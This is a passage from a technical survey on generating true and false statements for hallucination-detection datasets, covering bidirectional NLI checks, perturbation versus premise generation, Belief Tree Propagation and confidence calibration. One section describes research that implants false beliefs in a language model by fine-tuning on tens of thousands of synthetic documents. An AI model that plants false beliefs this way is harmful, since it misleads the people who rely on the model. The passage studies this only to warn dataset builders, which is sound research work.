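### Checking a statement in both directions

A builder can use an NLI model to identify what kind of statement a generator has produced. Entailment can hold in only one direction, so the builder has to run the model on each pair twice, once with the claim first and once with the generated statement first. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the results as follows. The examples use the claim "Mount Everest is 8,848 metres tall".

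| Claim first | Statement first | Relation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | Entailment | Equivalence | The height of Mount Everest is 8,848 metres |
| Entailment | Neutral | Entailment (a consequence) | Mount Everest is more than 8,000 metres tall |
| Neutral | Entailment | Reverse entailment (a premise) | Everest is 8,848 metres tall and Lhotse is 8,516 metres tall |
| Contradiction in either direction | | Contradiction | Mount Everest is 8,611 metres tall |
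| Neutral | Neutral | Discard | Climbers first reached the summit of Everest in 1953 |

*A Straightforward Pipeline for Targeted Entailment and Contradiction Detection* (2025) also compares each statement with the claim in both directions, but it uses only one direction for each relation. It finds premises by checking whether the statement entails the claim, and contradictions by checking whether the claim contradicts the statement. It therefore can't distinguish a premise from a restatement of the claim, because both entail the claim.

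Whether two sentences contradict each other should not depend on their order, but in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about one in ten contradiction judgements by language models changed when the sentences were swapped. Hou and colleagues accept a contradiction found in either order, which therefore lets in some doubtful cases. If the statements will be labelled false, it would be safer to require a contradiction in both orders.

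Pronouns also cause errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes an NLI model that was given the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The model labelled the pair neutral because the sentence did not identify "it". Generated statements should therefore use full names, as Hou and colleagues' prompts require.

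#### Missing premises

A check on a set of premises should also detect when one is missing. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave models either all the premises for a claim or a random selection with at least one missing, and asked whether the claim followed. The table shows accuracy on claims from EntailmentBank, where guessing would give 50%. The two NLI models are versions of DeBERTa and are much smaller than the other models.

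| Model | All premises present | Some premises missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| DeBERTa-v2 xxlarge | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7% | 16.8% |

Most of the general-purpose models labelled the claim as entailed even when premises were missing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models used their own knowledge in place of the missing premises. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Sonnet labelled the claim about summer sunlight as entailed when the only premise was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the Earth.

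The test probably exaggerates the problem. Random selection sometimes removes only a trivial premise, such as "A hemisphere of the Earth is a place", and most people would agree that the claim still follows. EntailmentBank has many such premises, and GPT-4o was much more accurate on incomplete evidence from the other three datasets, at 75% to 85%. The NLI models had the opposite weakness, rejecting about half of the complete sets on WiCE, so using them as a filter would discard many good premises.

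With a more detailed prompt to check whether the evidence was relevant and complete, GPT-4o recognised 62.9% of the incomplete EntailmentBank sets, up from 34.4%. However, its accuracy on complete sets fell from 97.4% to 88.2%.

These models are from 2024 or earlier, but newer models can also be too accepting. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, had physicians label 305 pieces of reasoning that a small model had written about real medical cases. Language models that judged these directly, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only 4–41% of the problematic pieces. Some of the misses may be due to the strict standard, which counted hedged or partly true statements as problematic.

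### Why most generated premises are evidence, not proof

Even if a dataset builder could check entailment perfectly, they would have few usable premises for a claim such as "Eating a balanced diet improves overall health". The table shows premises a generator might produce for this claim.

| Generated statement | Relation to the claim |
| --- | --- |
| A balanced diet makes people healthier overall | Restates it |
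| People who eat balanced diets have fewer heart attacks on average | Supports it without entailing it |
| A balanced diet provides the vitamins that the body needs | Supports it, on the assumption that people would otherwise lack vitamins |
| Anything that provides enough vitamins improves overall health, and a balanced diet provides enough vitamins | Entails it, but the first half is false |
| What people eat has no effect on their health | Contradicts it |

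The statements about heart attacks and vitamins are the most useful to someone deciding whether to believe the claim, but neither proves it. Healthier people might choose better diets, and a diet can supply vitamins while doing harm in some other way. Evidence raises the probability of a claim, whereas a premise that entails the claim makes it certain.

Adding a general rule can make evidence entail a claim, as the fourth statement shows. But this rule is false, because someone who already gets enough vitamins gains nothing from more. A weaker rule such as "Vitamins usually improve health" might be true, but then the claim no longer strictly follows. For broad claims about tendencies, a builder often can't write a true premise that entails the claim without repeating most of it.

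Hou and colleagues' prompts show how easily evidence can be mistaken for proof. The model is supposed to write supportive premises only if it judges the claim true, and contradictory ones only if it judges the claim false. One example supports the claim that renewable energy will reduce global greenhouse gas emissions with the premise that renewable sources generate electricity without emitting carbon dioxide. The premise is good evidence for the claim but doesn't prove it, because emissions could still rise if total energy use grew fast enough.

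Another example is the false claim that eating carrots improves night vision. The first "contradictory premise" is that this belief comes from Second World War propaganda, not scientific evidence. Propaganda can be true, so this casts doubt on the claim without contradicting it. The second premise accepts that carrots provide vitamin A but denies that they improve night vision beyond normal levels, which is close to just denying the claim.

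In a third example, the claim is that introducing invasive species does not affect native biodiversity, and the premise is that zebra mussels caused large declines in native mussels in North America. If the claim means that invasive species never have an effect, this one counterexample refutes it. A single unhealthy person with a balanced diet, however, does not refute a claim about what usually happens. Claims about what is always or never true are therefore much easier to contradict strictly than claims about tendencies.

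Confusing evidence with entailment produces wrong labels. The premise "Carrots are a source of vitamin A, which the eyes need" is true, even though it supports the false claim about night vision. A dataset builder who assumed that every premise for a false claim is false would label this one false.

A strict NLI check would avoid these errors by marking such statements neutral in both directions and discarding them. However, *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral label covers different kinds of pair, including those where one text is more specific and those where it adds unrelated information. Good evidence about vitamins would therefore get the same label as the date of the first ascent of Everest. Kohli and colleagues add a fourth label, "implied", for statements that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. This keeps the evidence,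 but the label does not show whether either statement is true.

Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, separate unstated assumptions based on general facts or common sense, which a reader can often supply, from those about a particular situation, which a reader cannot. "Everest is the tallest mountain on Earth" entails that Everest is taller than K2 if the reader knows that K2 is also a mountain on Earth. But inferring "Dan is older than his neighbour" from "Dan is 72" requires the neighbour's age, which general knowledge cannot provide. A dataset builder can add the missing fact in the first case, but should discard statements like the second.

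Checking entailment also does not detect false premises. In one of Sanyal and colleagues' examples, the premises "Exposure to sea air can cause scurvy" and "Scurvy is a kind of disease" lead to the conclusion that scurvy is a disease caused by exposure to sea air. The inference is reasonable, but the first premise is false because scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also mark later steps as supported when they rest on a false early premise. A builder who wants to use supporting premises as true statements has to check each one against a reliable source.

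## Choosing a method for concrete and for abstract claims

Perturbation needs a claim with a detail to change, and premise generation needs a claim that other statements could prove or refute. Many claims meet both conditions, so a dataset builder still has to choose a method. Hou and colleagues let the language model choose. Their method, Belief Tree Propagation, uses a two-way check to sort generated statements by their relation to a claim, and estimates whether the claim is true from the model's confidence in a tree of related statements. Although it uses altered statements and premises as evidence rather than as labelled data, the choice between them is the same.

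### The selection rule

With two selection prompts, the model chooses "Logical Relation", "Statement Perturbation" or "both". The instructions are to use perturbation for names, numbers and timestamps, and logical relations, meaning generated premises, for principles and causal claims. By this rule, the model would perturb a claim about Everest's height and generate premises for one about the benefits of a balanced diet, and it could reasonably choose "both" for the boiling point of water at sea level.

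The rule makes sense because a date has obvious alternatives, each of which contradicts the claim if only one date can be correct. A principle has no such list of alternatives, but a model can write about its causes, exceptions and consequences.

The rule is less helpful when a claim mentions a detail but isn't about it. "The 1953 ascent of Everest encouraged more people to take up climbing" contains a date and a name, but it makes a causal claim. Changing 1953 to 1954 makes the date wrong but doesn't settle whether the ascent encouraged anyone. A builder should ask which part of the claim is in question, not just whether it contains a number.

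Hou and colleagues state the rule but do not test it separately. A direct test would apply both methods to every type of claim and compare the results, or compare the model's choices with random ones.

### Alternatives from the model's own answers

Perturbation in Belief Tree Propagation does not use a list of replacements. The model supplies them in three steps, shown here with the first ascent of Everest:

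1. **Ask about the key detail.** From "Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit of Everest on 29 May 1953", the model writes a question such as "On what date did Hillary and Tenzing reach the summit of Everest?"
2. **Sample several answers.** The model might answer "29 May 1953" twice and "2 June 1953" once.
3. **Rewrite the claim to fit each answer.** The third answer gives "Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit of Everest on 2 June 1953."

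A random swap might have produced 8 May 1978, which a model could reject with only a rough estimate of when the first ascent took place. The date 2 June 1953 is a stronger test because it was one of the model's own answers. If every sampled answer matches the claim, the rewriting produces no competing date, which suggests that the model has high confidence in the claimed date, which may still be wrong.

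These alternatives can't be reliably labeled true or false. If the original claim is false, one of them may be true, and Hou and colleagues call the strategy "correction" in their results. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses similar alternatives to find out how many incompatible answers a model will endorse, so it accepts true alternatives as long as they conflict with the claim. It also accepts alternatives that an expert would find silly, because they only have to be plausible to the model under test.

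Someone who wants to make false statements can still use the procedure by starting from a verified claim whose relation has only one correct answer. Any answer that really differs from the verified one is then false, yet plausible to at least one model.

The model's alternatives do not always contradict the original statement. One of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's prompts asks for a plausible but inaccurate version of a fact, and one of its examples changes Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya, which does contradict the original. Another example changes "Wright airplanes were involved in fatal crashes" to a statement that people praised the planes for their safety, but these could both be true.

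Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore use an NLI model to give less weight to alternatives that do not contradict the claim. One claim was that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. The model correctly gave a contradiction weight of 0 to an alternative that only respelled the title as "Chandani Chowk to China". But it gave the full weight of 1 to an alternative in which she played Nandini in *Titanic*. That statement is false, but it does not contradict the claim, because the relation allows several values (an actress can play characters with the same name in two films).

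Premises have a different weakness, because they can depend on the model's first verdict. In Hou and colleagues' prompts, the model writes premises to fit that verdict, so if it wrongly accepts a claim, it will also argue for it. Maieutic prompting avoids this by asking the model to explain why the claim would be true and why it would be false. The perturbation method's question doesn't depend on a verdict either, so the model can still give an answer that conflicts with the claim.

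### How altered dates and premises change the probability

Belief Tree Propagation treats the truth of each statement as unknown and the model's confidence in that statement as evidence. It needs two sets of numbers to combine the evidence.

The first set gives the probability of each confidence score for true and for false statements. In Hou and colleagues' table, a score of 0.95 has a probability of 0.65 for true statements and 0.32 for false ones. (Their text gives 0.65 for false statements, which is a misprint, since equal probabilities would make the score uninformative.) For altered statements, their appendix uses 0.8 and 0.2 instead.

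The second set gives the probability that one statement is true, given whether another is true. For a statement that contradicts a claim, the method sets this probability to 0 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false.

The following calculation applies these numbers to a claim that the model scores at 0.95. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, its probability of being true is:

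0.65 / (0.65 + 0.32) = 0.67

This is much lower than 0.95 because about a third of false statements get the same score. The odds are 0.65 / 0.32, or about 2.03 to 1 in favour of the claim.

Suppose the claim gives someone's date of death, as in one of the trees in the paper, and the model also backs three other dates. If the claim is true, each of these dates is false, and the probability of the model backing it is 0.2. If the claim is false, each has an even chance of being true, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Each date therefore multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4:

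2.03 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.13

Odds of 0.13 to 1 are a probability of about 0.12.

Now suppose the claim is abstract and the model gives 0.95 to each of two premises that contradict it. The probability of that score is 0.32 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485 if it is false. Each premise therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.32 / 0.485, about 0.66, and the two together lower its probability only to about 0.47.

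Part of perturbation's large apparent advantage comes from treating the three dates as independent. A person dies only once, so at most one of the dates can be right. Suppose exactly one is right whenever the claim is false. The probability that the model backs all three is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, compared with 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 if the claim is true. The odds that the claim is true fall by a factor of 4 instead of about 16, which leaves its probability at about 0.34.

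| Contradicting statements | Dates, treated as independent | Dates, exactly one right if the claim is false | Premises scored 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The third column is constant because every extra date is false whether or not the claim is true, so the model's support for an extra date is not evidence for or against the claim. With three statements of each kind, the corrected figure for dates (0.34) is close to the figure for premises (0.37). The corrected figure may still be too low, because the list may not include the right date. If there is a 50% chance that the list includes it, the probability rises to 0.45.

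The premises may not be independent either. "What people eat has no effect on their health" and "Diet makes no difference to health" are the same premise in different words, so counting both would exaggerate the evidence.

#### Dividing confidence among the alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin study mutually exclusive answers directly. They found that when a model has little information about a subject, it is more likely to accept a claim just because someone has presented it. For example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

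The correction divides the model's confidence in the claim by its total confidence in the claim and its alternatives. If the model gives 0.95 to the claimed date and to each of three alternative dates, the corrected confidence is 0.95 / 3.8 = 0.25. The method makes no correction if the total is below 1, since the list of alternatives may have missed the right answer.

When asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, Qwen3-8B was 100% confident in "a gun", but also in "a bomb" and "a stash of drugs", and 99% confident in "a jar of pickles". Dividing by its total confidence across the candidate answers, 5.91, lowered its confidence in "a gun" to 0.17. The reference answer was "a machine gun", so "a gun" was nearly right, but the model's original confidence probably didn't reflect knowledge of the answer, since it was almost as high for the pickles.

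Another weight reduces the influence of alternatives that repeat one another. On trivia questions, the correction reduced the average gap between Qwen3-8B's confidence and its accuracy from 0.240 to 0.171. Without the NLI weights, the gap rose to 0.358, so dividing by a poorly weighted list of alternatives was worse than making no correction.

### Results on science answers and biographies

Hou and colleagues tested their strategies on FELM-Science, the science part of a benchmark of labelled model answers. They report AUROC, the percentage chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one. Guessing would score 50.

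| Statements in the tree | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All strategies | 79.1 |
| Altered statements only | 77.4 |
| No tree | 75.5 |
| Premises only | 70.2 |

Using premises alone made the detector 5.3 points worse than using no tree. This is surprising for science, where principles and causal claims are common and the selection rule should often favour premises. The order of steps in the prompts may be responsible. If the model wrongly accepts a claim, writes two supporting premises and scores each at 0.95, the tree increases confidence in the mistake. In the same kind of calculation as before, assuming an even chance that each premise is true if the claim is true, the claim's probability rises from 0.67 to 0.82.

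The full system beat altered statements alone by 1.7 points, so premises may still help with the claims they suit. That would fit the selection rule, but the scores combine all the claims, so they don't show whether premises helped with abstract ones or whether the model chose the right method for each claim. The gap is also weak evidence because it is small and comes from one subject.

AUROC depends only on how the statements rank, so the tree can score well even if treating mutually exclusive dates as independent makes its probabilities too extreme. Anyone who wants to use the numbers as probabilities, for example to discard every statement below 0.2, needs to check separately that they are calibrated.

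On biographies, the simpler method SelfCheckGPT scored 82.6, compared with 80.7 for Belief Tree Propagation. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same request and checks whether they support a statement. Biographies are full of names and dates, the details that the selection rule assigns to perturbation. Sampling whole biographies also produces alternatives, since a model that is unsure of a birthplace will tend to give different ones, and it doesn't require a separate question for each detail.

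Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results on biographies are consistent with this. Checking each claim against sampled biographies gave an AUROC of 77.1 for Qwen3-8B and 78.7 for Gemma-3-4B, while dividing confidence among alternatives gave 68.1 and 72.6. Averaging the two methods gave 76.7 and 79.3, so adding alternatives to sampling barely changed the ranking of claims, but it did make confidence match accuracy more closely.

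The choice of method also depends on whether the model's token probabilities are available. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. When they used only the model's text, their combined method had an AUROC of 60.5, well below the 75.0 for sampling. With token probabilities, it reached 78.6.

### Rules for simple contradictions, language models for complex ones

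An earlier project divided the work along similar lines, but according to the type of contradiction instead of the type of claim. Pielka, Schmidt and Sifa (2023), in *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules*, wanted a small dataset with clear examples of each type. They started from photo captions in SNLI and used rules for three types:

- **Antonyms:** a program looks up the opposite of an adjective or noun in WordNet, a database of word meanings. "Two blond women" becomes "two brunet women".
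- **Negation:** the program negates the verb, so that the women "are not hugging".
- **Numbers:** the program finds a number attached to a noun and makes it larger or smaller, so that two women become three.

GPT-4 wrote the contradictions that replacing a single word could not produce, such as those that depend on background knowledge. For a caption about a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down aeroplane, it wrote that aeroplanes are too large and tall for a horse to jump over. Each approach produced 500 pairs.

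The antonym rule and the GPT models both made mistakes. The rule turned "a young girl" into "a old girl", which is ungrammatical and odd. When Pielka and colleagues asked GPT models to write both sentences, one pair was "He cooked delicious pasta for dinner" and "The pasta cooked him deliciously for dinner". Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 made little difference.

They also had GPT-4 invent new types of contradiction, each with a description and an example. Some of the examples are not strict contradictions.

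| Type | First statement | Second statement | Could both be true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | A couple is playing with a little boy on the beach | A couple is playing with a dog on the beach | Yes, they could be playing with both |
| Temporal mismatch | The movie was released two months ago | The actors are currently filming the sequel | Yes |
| Causal mismatch | Eating a healthy diet leads to weight loss | Eating junk food leads to weight loss | Yes, if each does so for some people |
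| Quantitative mismatch | The match filled the stadium | Most of the stadium was empty at the match | No |

GPT-4 wrote the second statement in all four pairs and the first statement in the last three. The quantitative example contradicts a claim about a crowd without using a number, which shows what a language model can add. The causal example essentially replaces a healthy diet with junk food, and it fails to produce a contradiction because many different things can have the same effect.

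Pielka and colleagues describe their work as a vision paper with preliminary results. They did not measure how many of the pairs were valid or train a detector on them. Their examples support using rules for simple changes and show that a language model asked for a "contradiction" doesn't always produce one.

### Types of claim that need more than one rule

"Concrete" and "abstract" are broad labels, so a builder can choose a method more precisely by asking what evidence would settle a claim. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) does this for company reports by separating figures, numerical comparisons, looser comparisons, causal claims and descriptions, and assigning types of check to them. A program can recalculate a change in sales from the reported figures. For a causal claim, the check is whether a source explicitly supports the explanation. This measures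 faithfulness to the source, not whether the explanation is right.

A precise claim is not necessarily easier for a model to judge. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. All five were less accurate on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions (64.8% against 78.8% for GPT-4o). In a more detailed analysis of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the presence of numbers made no significant difference by itself.

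"Opinion" here refers to how a claim is worded, since Saju and colleagues had already removed claims they considered unverifiable. They suggest that the models rely on tone and plausibility. Alternatively, more of the opinions may have been false, so a model inclined to answer "false" would score better on them. Either way, the result is a reason to compare true and false statements written in the same style.

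#### Comparisons

"Everest is taller than K2" is easy to make false by reversing the comparison. A dataset builder who has verified both heights can also work out whether each version is true or false without a source for the comparison itself. However, a model may judge the reversed statement without comparing the heights.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which of two things was larger on measures such as height, length or population, and also asked for each thing's value. The models would have been more accurate if they had compared their own numbers. Their choices depended partly on which item came first, which was more famous and which was more strongly associated with words such as "longest".

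Order had the largest effect of the three. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their answers still didn't always match their own numbers. The larger models in this test relied less on such shortcuts, so today's leading models, which are far larger, may also rely on them less.

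This matters when a builder makes all the false statements by reversal. If every true statement has the form "Everest is taller than K2" and every false one has the form "K2 is taller than Everest", the larger item comes first only in the true ones. Using two words for the comparison removes the pattern:

| | Larger item first | Smaller item first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Everest is taller than K2 | K2 is shorter than Everest |
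| False | Everest is shorter than K2 | K2 is taller than Everest |

Neither the order of the items nor the adjective now predicts the label. Fame still could, because Everest is both taller and better known than the other item in its pair. Some pairs should therefore have a famous item that is smaller than an obscure one.

#### Causal claims

Swapping a name in a causal claim may leave it true, because effects often have several causes. Replacing "smoking" with "asbestos" in "Smoking causes lung cancer" produces another true statement. Premises about how the cause works, or about what happens without it, are usually better.

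Generated premises are difficult to check. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether models can tell if one statement explains another, and found that they rely on how similar the statements are. Larger models were better at recognising real explanations, but also more likely to mistake a shared subject for an explanation. A generated premise nearly always shares a subject with its claim, so a model used as a filter may accept it for that similarity rather than because it explains the claim.

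There is less evidence on how well complete fact-checking systems handle causal claims. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a competition for systems that check claims about images, the weaker entries struggled with causal claims, as in earlier competitions. The organisers warn that the test set contained few causal claims.

#### General claims

"Birds can fly" is true as people normally mean it, even though penguins can't. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) points out that "Penguins cannot fly" should therefore be neutral to "Birds can fly". It found that NLI models systematically get such exceptions wrong. If a model predicts that the two statements contradict each other, a dataset builder who trusts the prediction and knows that "Birds can fly" is true would wrongly label "Penguins cannot fly" false.

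One fix is to add "all" or "most" to the claim. A contradiction of "Most birds can fly" has to be about birds as a whole, such as "Fewer than a tenth of bird species can fly".

Exceptions can also change a model's answer when they shouldn't. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tests this by asking a model whether birds fly, then telling it that penguins don't and asking again. As controls, it replaces the exception with a supporting example ("Owls fly") or an irrelevant fact about hoes. These controls are worth copying because they help distinguish a response to the exception from a response to any added statement.

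#### Normative claims

A normative claim concerns what people should do, as in "Doctors should always tell patients the truth". It is easy to contradict this with "Doctors may sometimes lie to patients". But no database or measurement shows which claim is false, so a true-or-false label would record the dataset builder's moral view. It is safer to test whether a model accepts both claims.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) takes this approach. It translates models' answers to moral questions into modal logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory and what is possible, and looks for conflicts. In one case, one response made an equitable distribution strictly obligatory, while another permitted the opposing policy. Averaged over GPT, Llama and Mistral models, there were between 0.11 and 0.33 conflicts per scenario. Some conflicts could come from the translation, because ordinary writing rarely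 makes clear whether "should" means a strict duty or a recommendation.

#### Vague claims

One of the failures that Hou and colleagues show for Belief Tree Propagation involves a vague claim about the Linux operating system. "Linux is widely used" is a similar claim. Linux runs most web servers but a small share of desktop computers, so a premise about servers would support the claim and a premise about desktops would seem to contradict it, though both premises are true. Adding more premises doesn't help, because they may be about different interpretations of the claim. Perturbing the claim by replacing Linux with Windows doesn't help either, because the new statement is also true in one sense and doubtful in another.

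People have the same trouble. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), annotators checked medical claims from social media, including one that pineapple juice is "good for sinus issues". They disagreed about what such claims meant and therefore about whether the evidence supported them. They still found it hard to agree when given descriptions of the patients, treatment and outcome concerned.

A builder can deal with some vague claims before choosing a method. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* describes Claimify, a system that checks for ambiguous references and ambiguous sentence structures. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year. Claimify treats an ambiguity as resolvable if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the context. The Linux claim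 has a clear subject and a simple structure, so it might pass both checks and still need rewriting, for example as "Most web servers run Linux", which is specific enough to check.

#### Matching the method to the claim

| Type of claim | Example | Suitable method | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single value | Everest is 8,848 metres tall | Change the value | The new value may be an alias, a rounded figure or another correct answer |
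| Comparison | Everest is taller than K2 | Reverse it, using balanced wording | A model may judge by order or fame |
| Causal | Smoking causes lung cancer | Generate premises about how the cause works or what happens without it | Related statements may look like explanations, and an effect may have several causes |
| General | Birds can fly | Say "all" or "most", then generate premises about the whole group | A true exception may get a false label |
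| Normative | Doctors should always tell patients the truth | Generate a conflicting statement and test consistency only | There is no agreed fact to support a true-or-false label |
| Vague | Linux is widely used | Rewrite it as a specific claim or discard it | Each premise may be about a different meaning |

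## Training models on the generated statements

A false statement such as "Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit of Everest on 2 June 1953", which gives a date four days too late, only needs the right label when it is used in a test. How it enters the data also matters in training, because that determines what the model learns.

| Use of the statement | Effect of training |
| --- | --- |
| Plain text | The model becomes more likely to write the statement |
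| Labelled example | A classifier becomes more likely to answer "false" when it reads the statement |
| Text marked false | A language model becomes more likely to write "False" after the statement |
| Negative in contrastive learning | The model's internal representation of the statement moves away from those of true statements |
| Rejected answer in preference training | The model favours the true date over the false one |
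| Altered document | The model becomes more likely to answer "2 June 1953" when a document gives that date |

### The danger of plain text

Language models normally train by predicting each word of a text from the words before it. The loss is −Σ log p(word | earlier words), so training makes every word in the text more probable, whether or not the text is true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in a model by training it on generated text. For each fact, they fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 documents written by a language model, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where the wrong temperature would show up indirectly.

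For most of the 24 facts, the model used the falsehood in such tasks and defended it against a second model that argued the opposite. Telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false only slightly reduced its acceptance of the falsehood. The effect of training was less robust for blatant falsehoods. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model applied the law to physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

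The plausible errors that make good test items are also the ones a model learns most easily, which is a problem for dataset builders. A single altered sentence has far less effect than 40,000 documents, but Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents taught models a falsehood much better than paraphrases did. Generated premises may therefore be riskier than altered names, dates and numbers, because a set of premises supports a false claim with several different reasons, much like the supporting detail in those documents.

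*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to teach a model a general habit of accepting false facts by fine-tuning it on documents about many such facts, with the relevant fact stated before each document. The model accepted false facts more often as the number of training facts rose, but in some tests this method still worked less well than training on each fact separately.

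The other uses in the table avoid most of this risk if the loss covers only the intended output. For example, when a language model learns to write "False" after a statement, the loss should cover only the word "False".

### Labelled examples with changed names and numbers

A classifier is trained to minimize −log p(correct label | text), so its loss is 1.61 when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9. FactCC, a classifier trained this way on altered sentences, caught naturally occurring errors better than the same model trained on MNLI or FEVER.

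Wang and colleagues used misspelt names as well as altered numbers in their training data. They had the language model Mistral-7B change one or two letters of a name, following examples such as "Abraham Lincoln" to "Abrahem Lincoln". They preferred this to random typing errors because the results look more like real names. Of the roughly 490,000 training examples, about 19,500 had names and 20,600 had numbers.

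| Test | Without these examples | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered names | 64.0 | 84.8 |
| Altered numbers | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| Average of three existing benchmarks | 86.0 | 86.4 |

Training gives a large gain on errors made in the same way as the training examples, but a gain of only 0.4 points on the existing benchmarks.

Some of the labels are also debatable. "Archduchess Mari Louze was 18 years old when she married Napoleon" misspells Marie Louise's name, but most readers would recognize it. The new detector gave the sentence a consistency score of 0.44, compared with 0.97 from AlignScore. A detector trained to reject misspellings might also reject legitimate variants, such as "Mohammed" for "Muhammad". One example of an altered number changes "more than 10 years ago" to "more than 11 years ago", but both can be true.

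### From inserted errors to real ones

Lin and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on inserted errors could find natural ones. For HalluPeer, they had a language model insert errors into real peer reviews. The errors were of nine broad types, from wrong numbers to faulty reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on altered reviews from the ICLR 2024 conference, then ran it on the 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews in which experts had found 20 hallucinations.

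The detector flagged all 20, along with 22.1% of the other 1,141 reviews, or about 252. Its precision, the share of flagged reviews that really contained an error, was therefore:

20 / (20 + 252) = 0.074

About 93% of the flags were false alarms. The main reason is that real errors are rare. If a share π of reviews contain an error, and the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

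With r = 1 and f = 0.221, precision depends heavily on π.

| Reviews containing an error | Precision |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1.7%, as in the real reviews | 7% |

On altered NeurIPS reviews, where about half the items contained an error, the detector had a precision of 87%. The published scores imply a false-positive rate of about 13% on those reviews, so the detector also raised false alarms at a higher rate on real reviews. Even if its recall and false-positive rate had been the same on real reviews as on altered ones, its precision on the real ones would have been only about 10%, because they contained a smaller share of errors.

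The next table compares the detector with other models on the real reviews. The precision figures are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Errors found, out of 20 | False-positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 29.5% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on inserted errors | 16 | 23.1% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 0.3% | 85% |

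After training, Qwen3-32B raised about 84 fewer false alarms and found one more error. One extra error is too few to show that recall improved, and a perfect score on 20 errors is compatible with a true recall as low as about 83%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained on HalluPeer, missed three errors but raised only about three false alarms.

The trained detector could still be useful for screening, since a person would have to read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving the final decision to a human or a stronger model. When they separately checked 200 passages that their detector had flagged, they confirmed only 11 errors. Some false alarms were exaggerated, unsupported claims that reviewers had quoted from the paper under review.

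Qwen wrote all the errors in the detector's training data, but the detector also worked on errors inserted by Mistral and Llama models. Its scores usually changed by only a point or two. However, the Mistral and Llama errors followed the same taxonomy and instructions as Qwen's, and HaluCheck's fine-tuned models got worse on some datasets built in other ways.

### Negatives in contrastive learning

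Altered statements can also train the model that does the writing. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, trained summarisation models to separate correct summaries from false ones. Each article has two correct summaries: the original and a version translated into German and back. The model converts every summary into a list of numbers, and s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the lists for summaries i and j. For two correct summaries i and j, the loss is:

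−log [exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, j)) + Σ exp(s(i, k)))]

The sum runs over the false summaries k. Suppose two correct summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and the only false summary has a similarity of 0.8 to the first. The loss is 0.64. If training lowers the false summary's similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. The model also learns to write the original summary with the usual next-word loss, which does not apply to the false ones.

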